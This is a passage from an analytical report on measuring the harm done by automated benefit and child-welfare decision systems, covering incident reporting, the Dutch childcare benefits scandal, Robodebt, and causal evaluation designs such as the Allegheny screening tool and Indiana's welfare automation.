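With the limit at 1.2, the first group the test identified had a true relative risk of 1.65 to 1.70 in all three versions, so the method worked fairly well despite unhelpful reporting. Raising the limit from 1.2 to 1.8 multiplied the number of reports needed by 11 to 26. The less strict counting test was faster but sometimes seriously wrong. In the version with the least helpful reporting and a limit of 1.6, it identified groups whose average relative risk was only 1.05.

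The hypothetical office's 300 complaints would probably be enough to identify group B, because the group is so heavily over-represented. But the office would have to know which complainants belong to B, and many agencies don't ask.

### Collecting reports on purpose

In their 2026 paper, Dai and colleagues turn the idea into a general proposal called aggregated individual reporting. People affected by one specific system report their experiences of it, an administrator continually looks for patterns in the reports, and certain patterns lead to action the administrator specified in advance. They write that they know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

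They compare two American databases to explain why the second and third parts matter. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint to the company concerned, which must reply. Customers get answers, but the researchers know of no enforcement or legislation that came from studying the complaints together. Officials use VAERS, the vaccine database, to look for side effects that appear more often than expected, and a single report matters mainly as part of a pattern. Academics have also found worrying trends in the consumer complaints, so the difference lies in what officials do with the data.

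In the invented office, the scheme could be a short form linked from every letter that stops a payment. The form would ask for the claim number, what went wrong and what the claimant lost as a result. Because the office knows how many letters it sent, it would have the denominator for a reporting rate, which public databases lack. The office might commit to suspending any rule that leads to 20 reports in a week until someone has re-decided a sample of those cases.

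Who runs the scheme affects what it can achieve. The office could fix a fault the same day, but it could also ignore the reports or keep them secret. An ombudsman or a charity could publish them, but would have to persuade the office to act and might run out of money. Dai and colleagues give the example of UberCheats, a browser extension that collected drivers' data and no longer exists. They also accept that some reports will be mistaken or malicious, and that people may not know about the scheme or have time for it. For benefits, lack of time is probably the most serious problem, because someone who has just lost their income has more urgent things to do than fill in another form.

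### Should agencies have to report?

Voluntary schemes leave the work of spotting harmful systems to the people who were harmed. In *AI and the Public Sector*, published by the UK campaign organisation Open Rights Group, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) argues that this burden should fall on the state and its suppliers, and recommends mandatory incident reporting. In a foreword, the Labour MP Allison Gardner lists "denial of legal entitlements" among the impacts that public bodies should have to report. That wording would cover the case of the 4,000 much more clearly than the AI Act does, since it requires neither a death nor a breach of EU law.

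In *Governments Need to Increase and Interconnect Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop propose that governments link incident data to data on where and how much people use AI. Their paper is about language models, but doing the same for benefit systems would give something closer to an incident rate than a count of reports does, although incidents would still be under-reported.

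There are three main objections:

- **Burden.** If the office spent an hour on a report for each of 4,000 people, it would keep one employee busy for about two years. One report for each cause might take a few days in total. The objection is strong against reporting by person and weak against reporting by cause.
- **Blame.** An office that reports 1,500 wrong stops will look worse in the newspapers than one that reports none. Staff may also keep quiet to protect colleagues. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, tries to deal with this by stating that "reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing". Hennis thinks this helps to explain why OpenAI reported the German wiki when the law may not have required it. One company's decision, made while it was under public scrutiny, isn't much evidence about how a benefit office would behave.
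- **Noise.** The Commission defends its narrow reading of the AI Act partly because authorities could otherwise receive many reports that need no action. This is a fair worry if every wrong flag counts. But a rule that covered only faults affecting at least 50 people, say, would remove most of the trivia and still catch the two-payday fault. Smaller incidents and near misses could stay in an internal log, open to inspectors. The code of practice has a similar arrangement, in which near misses can prompt a company to reassess its risks without a report to the regulator.

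None of these seems a good reason to reject mandatory reporting for public bodies. A harder problem is that Article 73's deadlines start when somebody becomes aware of a serious incident. The hypothetical office has recorded all 5,000 of its stops as successes, so it could fully comply with a reporting law and file nothing. A law with penalties might even make managers less willing to look for incidents.

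A reporting duty therefore needs an independent way to find incidents that the agency hasn't noticed. Each year an ombudsman could re-decide 100 random stops, sort the wrong ones by cause, and compare the causes with the office's reports. In this office about 80 of the 100 would be wrong, and about 30 of those 80 would come from the two-payday fault. If the office had never reported that fault, the ombudsman could ask why and require the office to find the other people affected.

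## Consequences for the people affected

One of the 4,000 people whose payments the hypothetical office wrongly stopped might spend a morning on the phone and have her money back by Friday. Another might fall behind on his rent and lose his flat. Each counts as one wrong stop, so the office also needs to measure severity, meaning how much each wrong decision harmed the person.

### What an agency could record

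| Measure | What to count | Who holds the records |
|---|---|---|
| Money wrongly withheld | Payments that were due and didn't arrive, plus false debts collected | The agency |
| Days without payment | Days from the missed payday until the arrears arrive | The agency |
| Debt | New rent arrears, unpaid insurance premiums, loans | Landlords, insurers, credit agencies |
| Eviction | Court orders and actual evictions | Courts, bailiffs |
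| Health care use | New treatment, especially for mental illness | Insurers, health services |
| Children taken into care | Court orders, and placements outside the home | Courts, youth services |

The office could use its own payment ledger to work out how much money each person was owed and how many days they went without payment. It needs both figures because paying the arrears brings the amount owed back to zero, but someone who went 60 days without income may have borrowed at high interest to get through them.

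Health care use is harder to interpret. Someone under strain may see a doctor more often, or may put off treatment because she can't afford it, so either a rise or a fall can be a sign of harm.

### Equal error rates, unequal harm

Suppose the office can run its flagging system in two ways. It can ask flagged claimants for evidence and keep paying them until staff decide, or it can stop payments on the day of the flag and check afterwards. Either way, the system flags the same 5,000 people, 4,000 of whom are entitled to their £500 a month.

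When the office checks before stopping payments, 200 of the 4,000 people miss the letter and go 30 days without money. When it stops payments before checking, 3,000 people get them back after 15 days, 800 after 60 and 200 after 180. Assume that nobody is evicted after a 15-day gap, and that the risk of eviction is 0.5% after 30 days, 1% after 60 and 10% after 180.

| | Check first | Stop first |
|---|---|---|
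| Entitled people flagged | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| False discovery rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Entitled people who lost payments | 200 | 4,000 |
| Total days without payment | 6,000 | 129,000 |
| Money withheld | £100,000 | £2.15 million |
| Evictions | 1 | 28 |

Auditing the flags for errors would not show any difference between the two methods, although stopping payments first causes more than 20 times as many days without payment.

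The typical wait is also a poor measure of the worst harm. When the office stops first, the median wait is 15 days, but 20 of the 28 evictions happen among the 200 people who wait longest. Cutting the 15-day waits to a week would look like a big improvement but prevent no evictions. The office should therefore publish the number of people who wait more than, say, 60 days.

The office could also combine the measures into one severity score, but somebody would have to decide how many days without payment equal an eviction. Publishing them separately leaves that judgement to readers.

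### Linking records

For evictions, health and children, the office has to connect its own list of people with records that other bodies hold. The work goes roughly like this:

1. The agency lists the people it wronged, with their identity numbers and the date of the first wrong decision.
2. A statistics office replaces each identity number with a code that means nothing outside the office.
3. Researchers use the codes to join the list to other records, such as court orders. They never see the identity numbers.
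4. They do the same for similar people whom the agency did not wrong, because some of the people on the list would have lost their homes anyway.

CBS, the Dutch statistics office, followed this procedure for victims of the childcare benefits scandal in its child protection study, *Jeugdbescherming en de toeslagenaffaire* (2022). The study also used records of income, unpaid health insurance premiums and mental health care, so a country with good registers can obtain several of the measures in the table.

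The hardest part is often deciding whom to put on the agency's list. If the invented office listed all 5,000 people it stopped, a fifth would not have been entitled, and the results would mix them with those who were. If it listed only the 320 people its audit confirmed were wrongly stopped, there might be two or three evictions among them, too few for a comparison.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

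Parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit towards the cost of registered childcare. Toeslagen, the part of the tax authority that pays it, wrongly treated thousands of them as fraudsters and demanded repayment, in cases going back to about 2004.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobe Machines* (2021) describes a machine learning model that the Dutch tax authority used to score childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to be incorrect. Staff then reviewed the selected applications by hand. The model's indicators included whether the applicant was a Dutch national and the age of the applicant's citizen number, which can stand in for nationality because people who arrive as adults have recent numbers.

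The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that Toeslagen had used nationality both in the model and in its search for organised fraud. It ruled both uses discriminatory because they were out of proportion to their purpose. It also found that the finance minister, who was responsible for Toeslagen, had broken data protection law. Toeslagen shut the model down in July 2020.

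#### How small faults became large debts

The model only chose whom staff checked. The losses came from what Toeslagen did next. CBS, citing the final report of a parliamentary committee, describes three practices:

- **All or nothing.** If a parent had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a signature or not paying the whole of her own contribution, Toeslagen reclaimed the benefit for the entire year.
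- **80/20.** Toeslagen investigated parents in groups, on the assumption that most of a suspect group were guilty, so innocent parents faced intensive checks.
- **Intent or gross negligence.** Parents with this label could not get a suitable repayment plan.

Suppose a parent receives €12,000 in childcare benefit in a year and should pay €1,000 towards the childcare herself, but pays only €800. Toeslagen demands back the whole €12,000, which is 60 times the shortfall. An auditor who asked only whether she had broken a rule would mark the decision as correct, so the case would not count towards the error rate.

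Objecting often did little to help. Toeslagen left many objections unanswered for long periods, and until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted that the agency had to reclaim the full amount.

An advisory committee wrote of "institutional bias" in November 2019, according to the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the Dutch human rights institute. The parliamentary committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), concluded that the treatment of parents had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and blamed lawmakers and judges as well as Toeslagen.

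The people affected were already poorer than other parents who claimed the benefit. In the CBS study, 44% of victims had household incomes in the lowest fifth, compared with 11% of the other parents. Only 29% of victims were born in the Netherlands to two parents who were also born there, compared with 78% of the others. The odds of becoming a victim were almost nine times as high for parents of Turkish origin as for parents of Dutch origin, even after CBS adjusted for income, household type and other differences.

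The number of victims is not a count of the model's errors, though. The government later analysed the model's selections from 2014 to 2019, but the wrongful demands began years before 2014, and Toeslagen also chose people to investigate in other ways.

### Children placed outside the home

CBS counted 1,675 children of recognised victims whom the authorities had placed in foster families or institutions between 2015 and 2021. The mental health magazine GGZ Totaal reported that 555 of them were still away from home at the end of 2021. An earlier count, for 2015 to 2020, was 1,115. The new count is higher because it covers another year and because more parents had come forward. It is probably still too low, since CBS has no records of placements without a court order.

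The figure of 1,675 does not measure how many placements the scandal caused, because some of these families would have had children taken into care anyway. CBS therefore compared victims with other families. The data did not allow a separate analysis of placements, so the comparison covered all court-imposed child protection measures. These include supervision orders, which leave the child's upbringing to the parents but limit their authority.

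CBS began with more than 25,000 recognised victims but had the date of the first wrongful correction to their benefit for only about 7,500. Just under 5,000 of those dates fell between 2012 and 2018, the years for which CBS could follow families from one year before the correction to three years after. It then matched each victim to another parent who had claimed the benefit and whom the government had not registered as a victim. The two parents in each pair had the same origin, number of children and starting year, and a similar estimated chance of becoming a victim, based on ten characteristics including income, household type and age at the birth of the first child.

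| Households with a child protection measure | Victims | Matched families | All other claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the year before | about 3% | about 3% | under 1% |
| At some point in the three years after | 4% | 4% | 1% |

CBS found no evidence that becoming a victim of the scandal led to more measures, either on average or among low-income families, single parents or people with a migration background. The victims' risk was already high in the year before they became victims and did not rise significantly afterwards, so a simple comparison with other claimants would have suggested that the scandal quadrupled the risk.

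This is good evidence against a large average effect, but it does not rule out a smaller one. With almost 5,000 families in each group and rates of about 4%, chance alone could produce a difference of about 0.8 percentage points either way. Among all the parents the government has recognised as victims, 0.8 points would be roughly 350 families.

The harm could also be concentrated. CBS did not know whether a family faced a demand for €1,500 or €50,000, or when Toeslagen actually collected the money. If the risk doubled from 4% to 8% for the tenth of families with the largest debts and did not change for the rest, the average would rise by only 0.4 percentage points, which this study would probably miss.

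Some of the matched families may have been victims themselves, since the government recognised more than 18,000 parents as victims after CBS received its list. Including any such families would make the two groups look more alike than they should.

Researchers need other methods to find out what happened to individual children. *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025), the report of the government-appointed Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, drew on conversations with children and parents and on case files. It describes damaged relationships between children and parents, and fewer and looser friendships. Its appendices include CBS's explanation of why it would not make its data available to the committee. A statistics office typically promises never to release anything that could identify a person, so it can count the children who need help but can't tell anyone who they are.

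The government could look for individual cases by reassessing the placement files. It had promised to do so, but the reassessment was on hold in September 2026, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026). The government plans to apologise to the placed children in January 2027, according to Nieuws.nl's *Excuses aan uithuisgeplaatste kinderen toeslagen in januari* (2026).

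### Deaths after Robodebt letters

The most serious figure in the debate over Robodebt is 2,030 deaths. McCutchan, in *No evidence to show Robodebt caused more than 2,000 deaths*, a fact check from RMIT University in Melbourne, traces it to the government's answer to a question from Senator Rachel Siewert. The department reported that, between July 2016 and October 2018, 2,030 people had died after receiving one of the 925,000 letters it had sent asking people to confirm their income. It classified 663 of the dead as "vulnerable", a category that includes people with mental health problems. The letters came before any demand for money, and 812 of those who later received a debt notice had died.

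The department did not record causes of death, but the Labor MP Aly (2020), in *Federal Parliament*, listed the 2,030 deaths among the figures she called "the direct result" of the scheme. The head of the Department of Social Services vehemently denied that people had died over Robodebt, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Robodebt and suicide* (2020).

Neither conclusion follows from the figure, because among 925,000 adults many will die in any two-year period. A rough calculation shows how much depends on the baseline, which is the number of deaths to expect without the scheme:

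1. If the department sent the letters evenly over the 28 months, it observed each person for 14 months on average. That gives 925,000 × 14 ÷ 12, or about 1.08 million person-years.
2. The death rate was therefore 2,030 ÷ 1.08 million, or about 1.9 per 1,000 people a year.
3. If similar welfare recipients who got no letter died at 1.8 per 1,000, the baseline is about 1,940 deaths, and there were about 90 extra. If they died at 2.0 per 1,000, the baseline is about 2,160, and there were about 130 fewer deaths than expected.

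Changing the baseline death rate by 0.2 per 1,000 turns an apparent excess of deaths into an apparent shortfall. A shortfall also would not prove that the scheme caused no deaths. If it had caused 100 suicides, the death rate would have risen by only about 0.1 per 1,000, which is close to the variation expected from chance.

Suicides would be a better outcome to compare than all deaths. McCutchan reports that the psychologist Jane Pirkis estimated that Australia had about 6,500 suicides in the period and thought it unlikely that Robodebt had caused a third of them. The royal commission found it "difficult to see how such information could be reliably gathered". That seems right for a count of suicides the scheme caused, but a statistics office could link the list of people who got a letter to registered causes of death and compare their suicide rate with that of similar people who did not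 get one.

Evidence about individual deaths does not depend on a baseline death rate. Siewert (2019) had heard of five families who linked a relative's suicide to a Robodebt letter. Two mothers testified to the royal commission about their sons' suicides, and the commission held the scheme responsible for "heartbreak and harm" to families like theirs. Osborne and Torre (2023) report in *Morrison government was warned "robodebt" would cause harm, especially in Indigenous communities* that the commission also found two departments had failed to respond properly to deaths. An agency that hears of such a death should investigate it straight away, whatever the overall death rate.

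### Compensation as an indicator

Governments often describe the scale of a failure by the total compensation they have paid. By the end of 2025, 69,577 Dutch parents had applied for redress and the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). The government had awarded these victims an average of €40,418 each, or almost €1.8 billion in total.

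These figures came very late. Toeslagen's wrongful demands began around 2004, but the government only set up a body to compensate parents in 2020. The Ministerie van Financiën (2024) reported that about 25,000 victims had been recognised by July 2022 and 37,700 by October 2024. About 14,740 parents, a third of those now recognised, failed the initial check and succeeded only after a fuller assessment. The number of recognised victims kept rising long after the worst of the scandal was over, so an official who relied on it would have thought the scandal was still growing.

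The amounts also depend on the rules. Parents get 25% of the sum they wrongly lost and €500 for each half-year that the problem lasted, with a minimum of €30,000 in total. Compare two families, each of which had problems for six years:

| | Smaller loss | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|
| Money wrongly lost | €4,000 | €19,000 |
| 25% of that | €1,000 | €4,750 |
| €500 × 12 half-years | €6,000 | €6,000 |
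| Total, including the money itself | €11,000 | €29,750 |
| After the minimum | €30,000 | €30,000 |

About 61% of recognised parents received no more than €30,000, so the average payment is a poor measure of how their losses differed. Compensation includes an amount for each half-year up to the date of the assessment, so a family already above the minimum gets €2,000 more if the government takes two years longer to assess it.

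It is uncertain how many recipients of compensation were victims. According to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), the newspaper NRC reported that the ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims, which would be almost half of the total. In a letter to parliament from the Ministerie van Financiën (2026), the state secretary, Sandra Palmen, called the report incorrect and incomplete. Her main argument was that postal records show that Toeslagen sent a standard letter, but not whether or how the parent replied. She refused to reassess everyone, saying it would alarm parents and cause delays. Reassessing a random 400 recipients, with a guarantee that nobody would lose money, would meet most of that objection and estimate the share who were not victims to within about 5 percentage points.

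Court cases can change the total without any new harm occurring. Hart van Nederland's *Doorbraak voor toeslagenouders* (2026) reported that in September 2026 an independent examination in a civil case linked one family's psychological problems to the scandal, which their lawyer called a first. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, the Dutch MPs Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked the government about a judgment from November that held the state liable for harm to a victim's children. If other children can rely on that judgment, the bill could rise considerably. Robodebt's second settlement increased the Australian total about fivefold, years after the scheme ended.

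The Dutch total will keep growing. By June 2026 more than 20,000 parents had applied for extra damages, and the ministry expected about 26,000. The foundation that handles most of these claims was settling about 300 a month and would have to settle at least 675 to meet the government's target of finishing by the end of 2027, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026).

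The claim files may be more useful than the payments for measuring harm. Parents whose losses exceed the standard amounts can ask for an individual calculation, which covers medical costs, lost income, the loss of a home, business losses and the cost of replacement childcare. Counting how many families report each kind of loss would give a rough picture of severity. The count would be incomplete because parents have to show that the benefit problems caused the loss, and families that lost their homes may well have lost the documents they need to do so.

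### Harm that leaves no record

Some harm never appears in anyone's files. If the invented office sends a woman a false demand for £900 and she borrows the money from her brother to pay it, the office's accounts will record the £900 as a recovered overpayment.

A person might be so shaken by an investigation that he never claims benefits again, even when he loses his job two years later. The benefits office would see only that it had one fewer claim. Dutch officials estimate that about 3% of people entitled to childcare benefit in 2021 did not claim it, but a national rate can't show whether wrongly accused parents are less likely to claim than others. Researchers could find out by linking the list of victims to income and benefit records, at least for people whose entitlement they can work out from the registers.

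The office could find some of the false debts by auditing debts that people paid without objecting. To learn about other harms, it has to ask people. A survey should include similar claimants whose payments the office never stopped. It should ask everyone the same questions, such as whether they borrowed money for food last winter, before it mentions the office. Otherwise people may blame the office for all their troubles, or leave out those they don't connect with it.

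The people who suffered most may be the hardest to reach, because they have moved or don't open official letters. Suppose the office writes to 400 randomly chosen people whose payments it stopped, to ask whether they have avoided claiming money they were due. It gets 240 replies, and 24 people (10%) say they have. Interviewers then pick 40 of the 160 who didn't reply, visit them at home or trace them through relatives, and find that 10 (25%) have done the same. If those 40 are typical of the 160, about 40 of the people who didn't reply have avoided claiming:

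(24 + 40) ÷ 400 = 16%

Among all 5,000 people stopped, that would be about 800, instead of the 500 estimated from the postal replies alone. The 25% comes from only 40 interviews, so the estimate is rough, but ignoring the people who didn't reply would have missed more than a third of the harm. An advice charity would probably be better placed than the office to run the survey, since people who are afraid of the office are unlikely to say so to its staff.

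## Whether the system caused the harm

The invented office now knows that it wrongly stopped 4,000 people's payments and roughly what this cost them, but not how many of them would have kept their money if it had never installed the system. Some might have lost it anyway, because staff who pick claims by hand also pick wrong ones, and a harsh law does harm whether staff or a system applies it.

The system's effect is the harm that occurred minus the counterfactual harm, which is the harm the same people would have suffered over the same period without the system. Nobody can observe the counterfactual harm, so researchers estimate it from people or places that the system didn't reach.

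Suppose that without the system, staff would have chosen claims by their own judgement, and nine in ten of their stops would have been wrong. The system's effect depends on how many claims they would have stopped:

| | Staff would have stopped 5,000 | Staff would have stopped 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong stops without the system | 4,500 (90%) | 900 (90%) |
| Wrong stops with the system | 4,000 (80%) | 4,000 (80%) |
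| **Effect of the system** | 500 fewer | 3,100 more |

The system is more accurate than the staff in both columns, but in the right-hand column it harms 3,100 more people, because a computer can flag 5,000 claims about as easily as 1,000. An agency that compared only error rates would report an improvement in both cases.

How much harm the system caused also depends on what would replace it. Suppose it stopped 5,000 claims, 4,000 of them wrongly. If the office would otherwise have stopped 5,000 claims at random, about 4,900 of those stops would have been wrong, so the system prevented about 900 wrongful stops. If the office would otherwise have checked nobody, the system caused all 4,000 wrongful stops, though without it the office would also have kept paying the 1,000 people whose claims were rightly stopped.

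### Data, model, policy and caseworker

A benefit may be wrongly stopped for four reasons. The data may be wrong, as when the office's records mix up two people with the same name. The model may misclassify accurate data, as when it counts two paydays in one month as a pay rise. The rule or policy may be at fault, as in Robodebt, where the software calculated debts as the government had designed it to. Or the caseworker may misread the evidence or defer to the system's flag.

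These sources often act together. The part-time worker with two paydays lost her money because the system misread her wages, the office stops payments before it checks, and no caseworker questioned the flag. Changing any one of these would have prevented the loss.

This means shares of the blame needn't add up to 100%. Correcting the payday fault would have prevented 1,500 of the office's 4,000 wrong stops, and checking claims before stopping them would have prevented 3,800. These add up to 5,300, more than the total number of wrong stops, because either change would have protected many of the same people. Evaluators can therefore give a figure for how many wrong stops each change would prevent, but no single figure for how much of the harm was the model's fault.

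The office can check whether a faulty rule caused the harm by running last year's claims through the corrected version and counting the flags that disappear. It can't rerun caseworkers' decisions in the same way, so measuring their part in the harm requires a comparison.

### "A human always makes the final decision"

HMRC told auditors that a member of staff made each decision to suspend Child Benefit, and officials in several US states stress the same about their SNAP tools. As a defence of the model, the argument needs more than that:

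1. A caseworker makes every final decision.
2. The caseworker judges the case independently of the flag.
3. That judgement catches the wrong flags.
4. A wrong flag does no harm once a caseworker has caught it.

Therefore the model does no harm.

The first premise is often true, and a court or an auditor can check it from the logs. The other premises are about how people behave, and some of the best evidence on that comes from child protection. Since August 2016, call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool when deciding whether to investigate a report of child neglect. The tool is a statistical model that scores each report from 1 to 20, based on the risk that a court will remove the child from home within two years.

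Screeners' decisions moved closer to the scores after the tool arrived, so the tool was influencing them, but they didn't follow it blindly. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a period when a technical glitch produced some wrong scores, and found that screeners were less likely to follow those. This is encouraging, but the glitch affected few reports, and most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. Screeners may find it harder to catch a badly wrong score that looks plausible. According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), screeners also received little information about how the tool worked and thought it unreliable, which would make them sceptical of good and bad scores alike.

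Staff seem to defer to a tool more when it is harder to disagree with it. In Allegheny, the default is to investigate when a family with a child aged 16 or under scores above 17, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to do otherwise. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) found that the tool raised investigation rates mainly among these highest-scoring reports.

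A county in the western United States gave its screening teams a similar score with no default attached. Because of a technical limit, its software could show the score in morning meetings but not afternoon ones, and *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares the two. Having the score available slightly reduced investigations of low-risk families, and the effect faded with time. After the launch, staff consulted the score in at most 4,424 of the 5,864 morning-meeting cases in the sample, or about 75%. The estimated effect is a little uncertain because the researchers had no reliable record of which cases went to morning meetings before the launch.

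The third premise fails outright in some cases. In Michigan, 44% of MiDAS's fraud findings were wrong even after an investigator had handled them. Agencies sometimes answer by quoting an override rate, the share of flags that staff reject, but this doesn't show whether staff reject the right ones. Suppose the invented office's caseworkers clear 1,500 of the 5,000 flags before any payment stops:

| | Wrong flags cleared (of 4,000) | Right flags cleared (of 1,000) |
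|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers can tell the difference | 1,450 (36%) | 50 (5%) |
| Caseworkers can't | 1,200 (30%) | 300 (30%) |

The override rate is 30% in both rows, but in the lower row the caseworkers' decisions are no better than chance. To tell the two cases apart, the office has to audit some cleared flags as well as some upheld ones.

An agency could use closed cases to test whether a system's flags cause staff to stop claims, so that nobody loses money. Staff would re-decide 200 old claims, 100 of them chosen at random to carry a flag that the system never raised. If staff stop 30 of the flagged claims and 10 of the others, the flag itself accounts for about 20 of the 30 stops. The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) avoids this influence in its advances model by hiding the score from staff and mixing in control cases.

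The fourth premise is wrong wherever payment pauses until a caseworker responds. It also leaves out the model's effect on who gets reviewed. Careful staff might wrongly refuse only 5% of the entitled people they review, mostly because documents go missing. They would then wrongly refuse 200 people if the system sent them 4,000 entitled people, but 50 if it sent them 1,000. Caseworkers would make all 200 mistakes, but 150 of them would happen because the model flagged 3,000 more entitled people.

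Human review can prevent a lot of harm, but the presence of a caseworker doesn't show that it does. An agency that relies on human review can measure how much harm it prevents.

### Designs that isolate the effect

| Design | What it compares | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Random control group | Cases that chance exposed to the system and cases that it didn't | An agency willing to randomise, and the same follow-up for both groups |
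| Staggered rollout | The change in places that have the system and the change in places that don't yet | Records from before the launch, and places that were on similar trends |
| Score threshold | People just above the cut-off and people just below it | The scores, many cases near the cut-off, and no way for staff to nudge people across it |
| Before and after | The same agency earlier and later | Nothing else that matters changing at the same time |

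#### Random control groups

The invented office could withhold a random 500 of its 5,000 flags from staff. Three months later, 22% of the people it acted on are behind with their rent, compared with 12% of those it left alone. Because the groups were chosen at random, the 10-point difference is the effect of acting on a flag, give or take about 3 points. Among the 4,500 people the office acted on, that is between about 310 and 590 extra households in arrears.

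Withholding flags for three months means the office keeps paying about 100 people who aren't entitled, which costs £150,000 at £500 a month each. The experiment measures how flags affect people, whereas DWP's control group shows whether flags find more fraud than chance would.

Randomised trials are practical even in very sensitive work, and they can show that a system prevented harm, as any fair method must be able to do. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a 14-month trial in Northampton County covering 4,752 reports about children. Supervisors saw a risk score for some cases and only the usual records for others. With the score, the agency placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, while little changed for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that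 racial gaps widened. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes an earlier randomised trial in a Colorado county, where giving staff access to a score reduced the number of children treated in hospital for injuries.

#### Score thresholds

If an office flags everyone who scores above 0.70, a person who scores 0.71 is probably much like one who scores 0.69, but only the first loses her money. Comparing people just above and just below the cutoff is therefore close to an experiment.

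*Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025) compares children just above and just below the score at which a report leads to an investigation by default. Those just above had fewer injuries and more preventive health care over the next two months, but their parents were more likely to go to jail. The method estimates the effect of an investigation on families near that score, but not on families with much higher scores. It also doesn't show whether staff without a model would have picked better cases.

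#### Before and after

Agencies most readily compare outcomes before and after deployment, but this design is the easiest to get wrong. In Allegheny County, screeners use the tool only for reports that are mostly about neglect, because the law requires staff to investigate every report of abuse. After the county introduced the tool, the chance that an investigated neglect report led to an open case fell by 20%. But it also fell by 18.4% for abuse reports, according to the county's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), a summary of work by Stanford researchers. Nearly all of the drop for neglect reports was therefore probably due to other changes in the county.

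Before-and-after comparisons can mislead in other ways. The "after" period in that evaluation ran from October 2019 to March 2021, so it included the first year of the pandemic. Agencies often buy a system after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway. Agencies also usually introduce new staff, letters and procedures along with a new system, so the comparison measures the combined effect of all these changes.

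### Indiana's automated welfare offices

In 2006 Indiana gave IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to help administer welfare. Online forms and call centres replaced the local caseworkers who had guided each family through its claim. The new system automated paperwork but did not use a predictive model, and state officials still made the final decisions on eligibility.

The call centres were soon overwhelmed. The system treated mistakes on forms as refusals to cooperate, and the notices that followed didn't identify the mistake. About 11,000 documents were unprocessed in December 2007, and about 283,000 had gone missing by early 2009.

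Indiana introduced the system in 12 counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and 20 more in May 2008, then halted the rollout with 59 of its 92 counties converted. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) compares the converted counties with the unconverted ones, except the two most populous, which were too unlike the rest. It subtracts the change in the unconverted counties from the change in the converted ones, a method called difference-in-differences. The method works if both groups would have followed the same trend without the system, and SNAP enrolment in the two groups had moved in parallel for 18 years.

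Comparing the converted counties with those that didn't have the system matters a great deal here because the Great Recession was pushing people onto benefits. Six months after conversion, the share of people on SNAP had fallen by 10% in the first counties but by 3% or less in the later ones. Because enrolment had been rising in the counties without the system, a before-and-after comparison would have wrongly suggested that the later conversions went fairly well.

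| | Enrolment one year after conversion, relative to other counties | How often people must prove eligibility again |
|---|---|---|
| Cash aid for families (TANF) | −24% | Every 6 months |
| SNAP | −15% | Every 6 to 12 months |
| Medicaid (health cover) | −4% | Every 12 months |

Among people who had been receiving all three benefits, Wu and Meyer found that TANF enrolment fell by 11.5% over three years, SNAP by 4.2% and Medicaid by almost nothing. This suggests that TANF's larger losses overall were not simply due to its recipients being the least able to cope with the new process. The same system harmed the same people more in some programmes than in others, apparently because those programmes made them deal with it more often. The harm here came from the system and the programmes' rules together.

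#### Who dropped out

Wu and Meyer linked the benefit records to tax records to see who had left. The people still receiving SNAP in the converted counties were slightly poorer on average than recipients had been before, relative to the other counties. An official could take this as good news, because the extra paperwork seemed to have put off people who needed help least.

Among new applicants, the people the process deterred were probably better off, since those who got onto SNAP in converted counties had incomes 8.9% lower than new recipients elsewhere. The opposite was true of existing recipients. Those who left SNAP in converted counties had incomes 7.9% lower than leavers in other counties, and their households were 5.1% more likely to include a disabled person. This difference did not show up in the average, which combined the two groups.

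Some of the damage also lasted. Four years after Indiana scrapped the system, Medicaid enrolment in the converted counties was still 2% lower.

The study measures enrolment, not wrongful refusals, and some of those who left may no longer have been eligible. The system also reached whole regions at once, which leaves few independent comparisons. When Wu and Meyer allowed for that, the evidence for SNAP and TANF was weaker but held up, while the Medicaid result could have been chance. Still, it is hard to explain a sudden 15% drop in food aid in those counties at those dates by anything but the new system.

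### Why the Allegheny studies disagree

Half of the neglect reports in Allegheny involve a Black child, though only 13.5% of the county's population is Black. Before the tool, screeners sent reports about Black children for investigation 10.9 percentage points more often than reports about White children. Rittenhouse and colleagues (2026) studied 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 and found that the tool narrowed this gap by 3.3 points. Among the highest-scoring reports, where the default applies, the tool narrowed the gap by 6 points, about two-thirds of the earlier gap in that group.

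*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) found that the child welfare screening tool on its own would have made more racially unequal decisions than the screeners did. Another team estimated that the tool would have recommended investigating two-thirds of Black children and about half of other children, according to Medical Xpress (2022).

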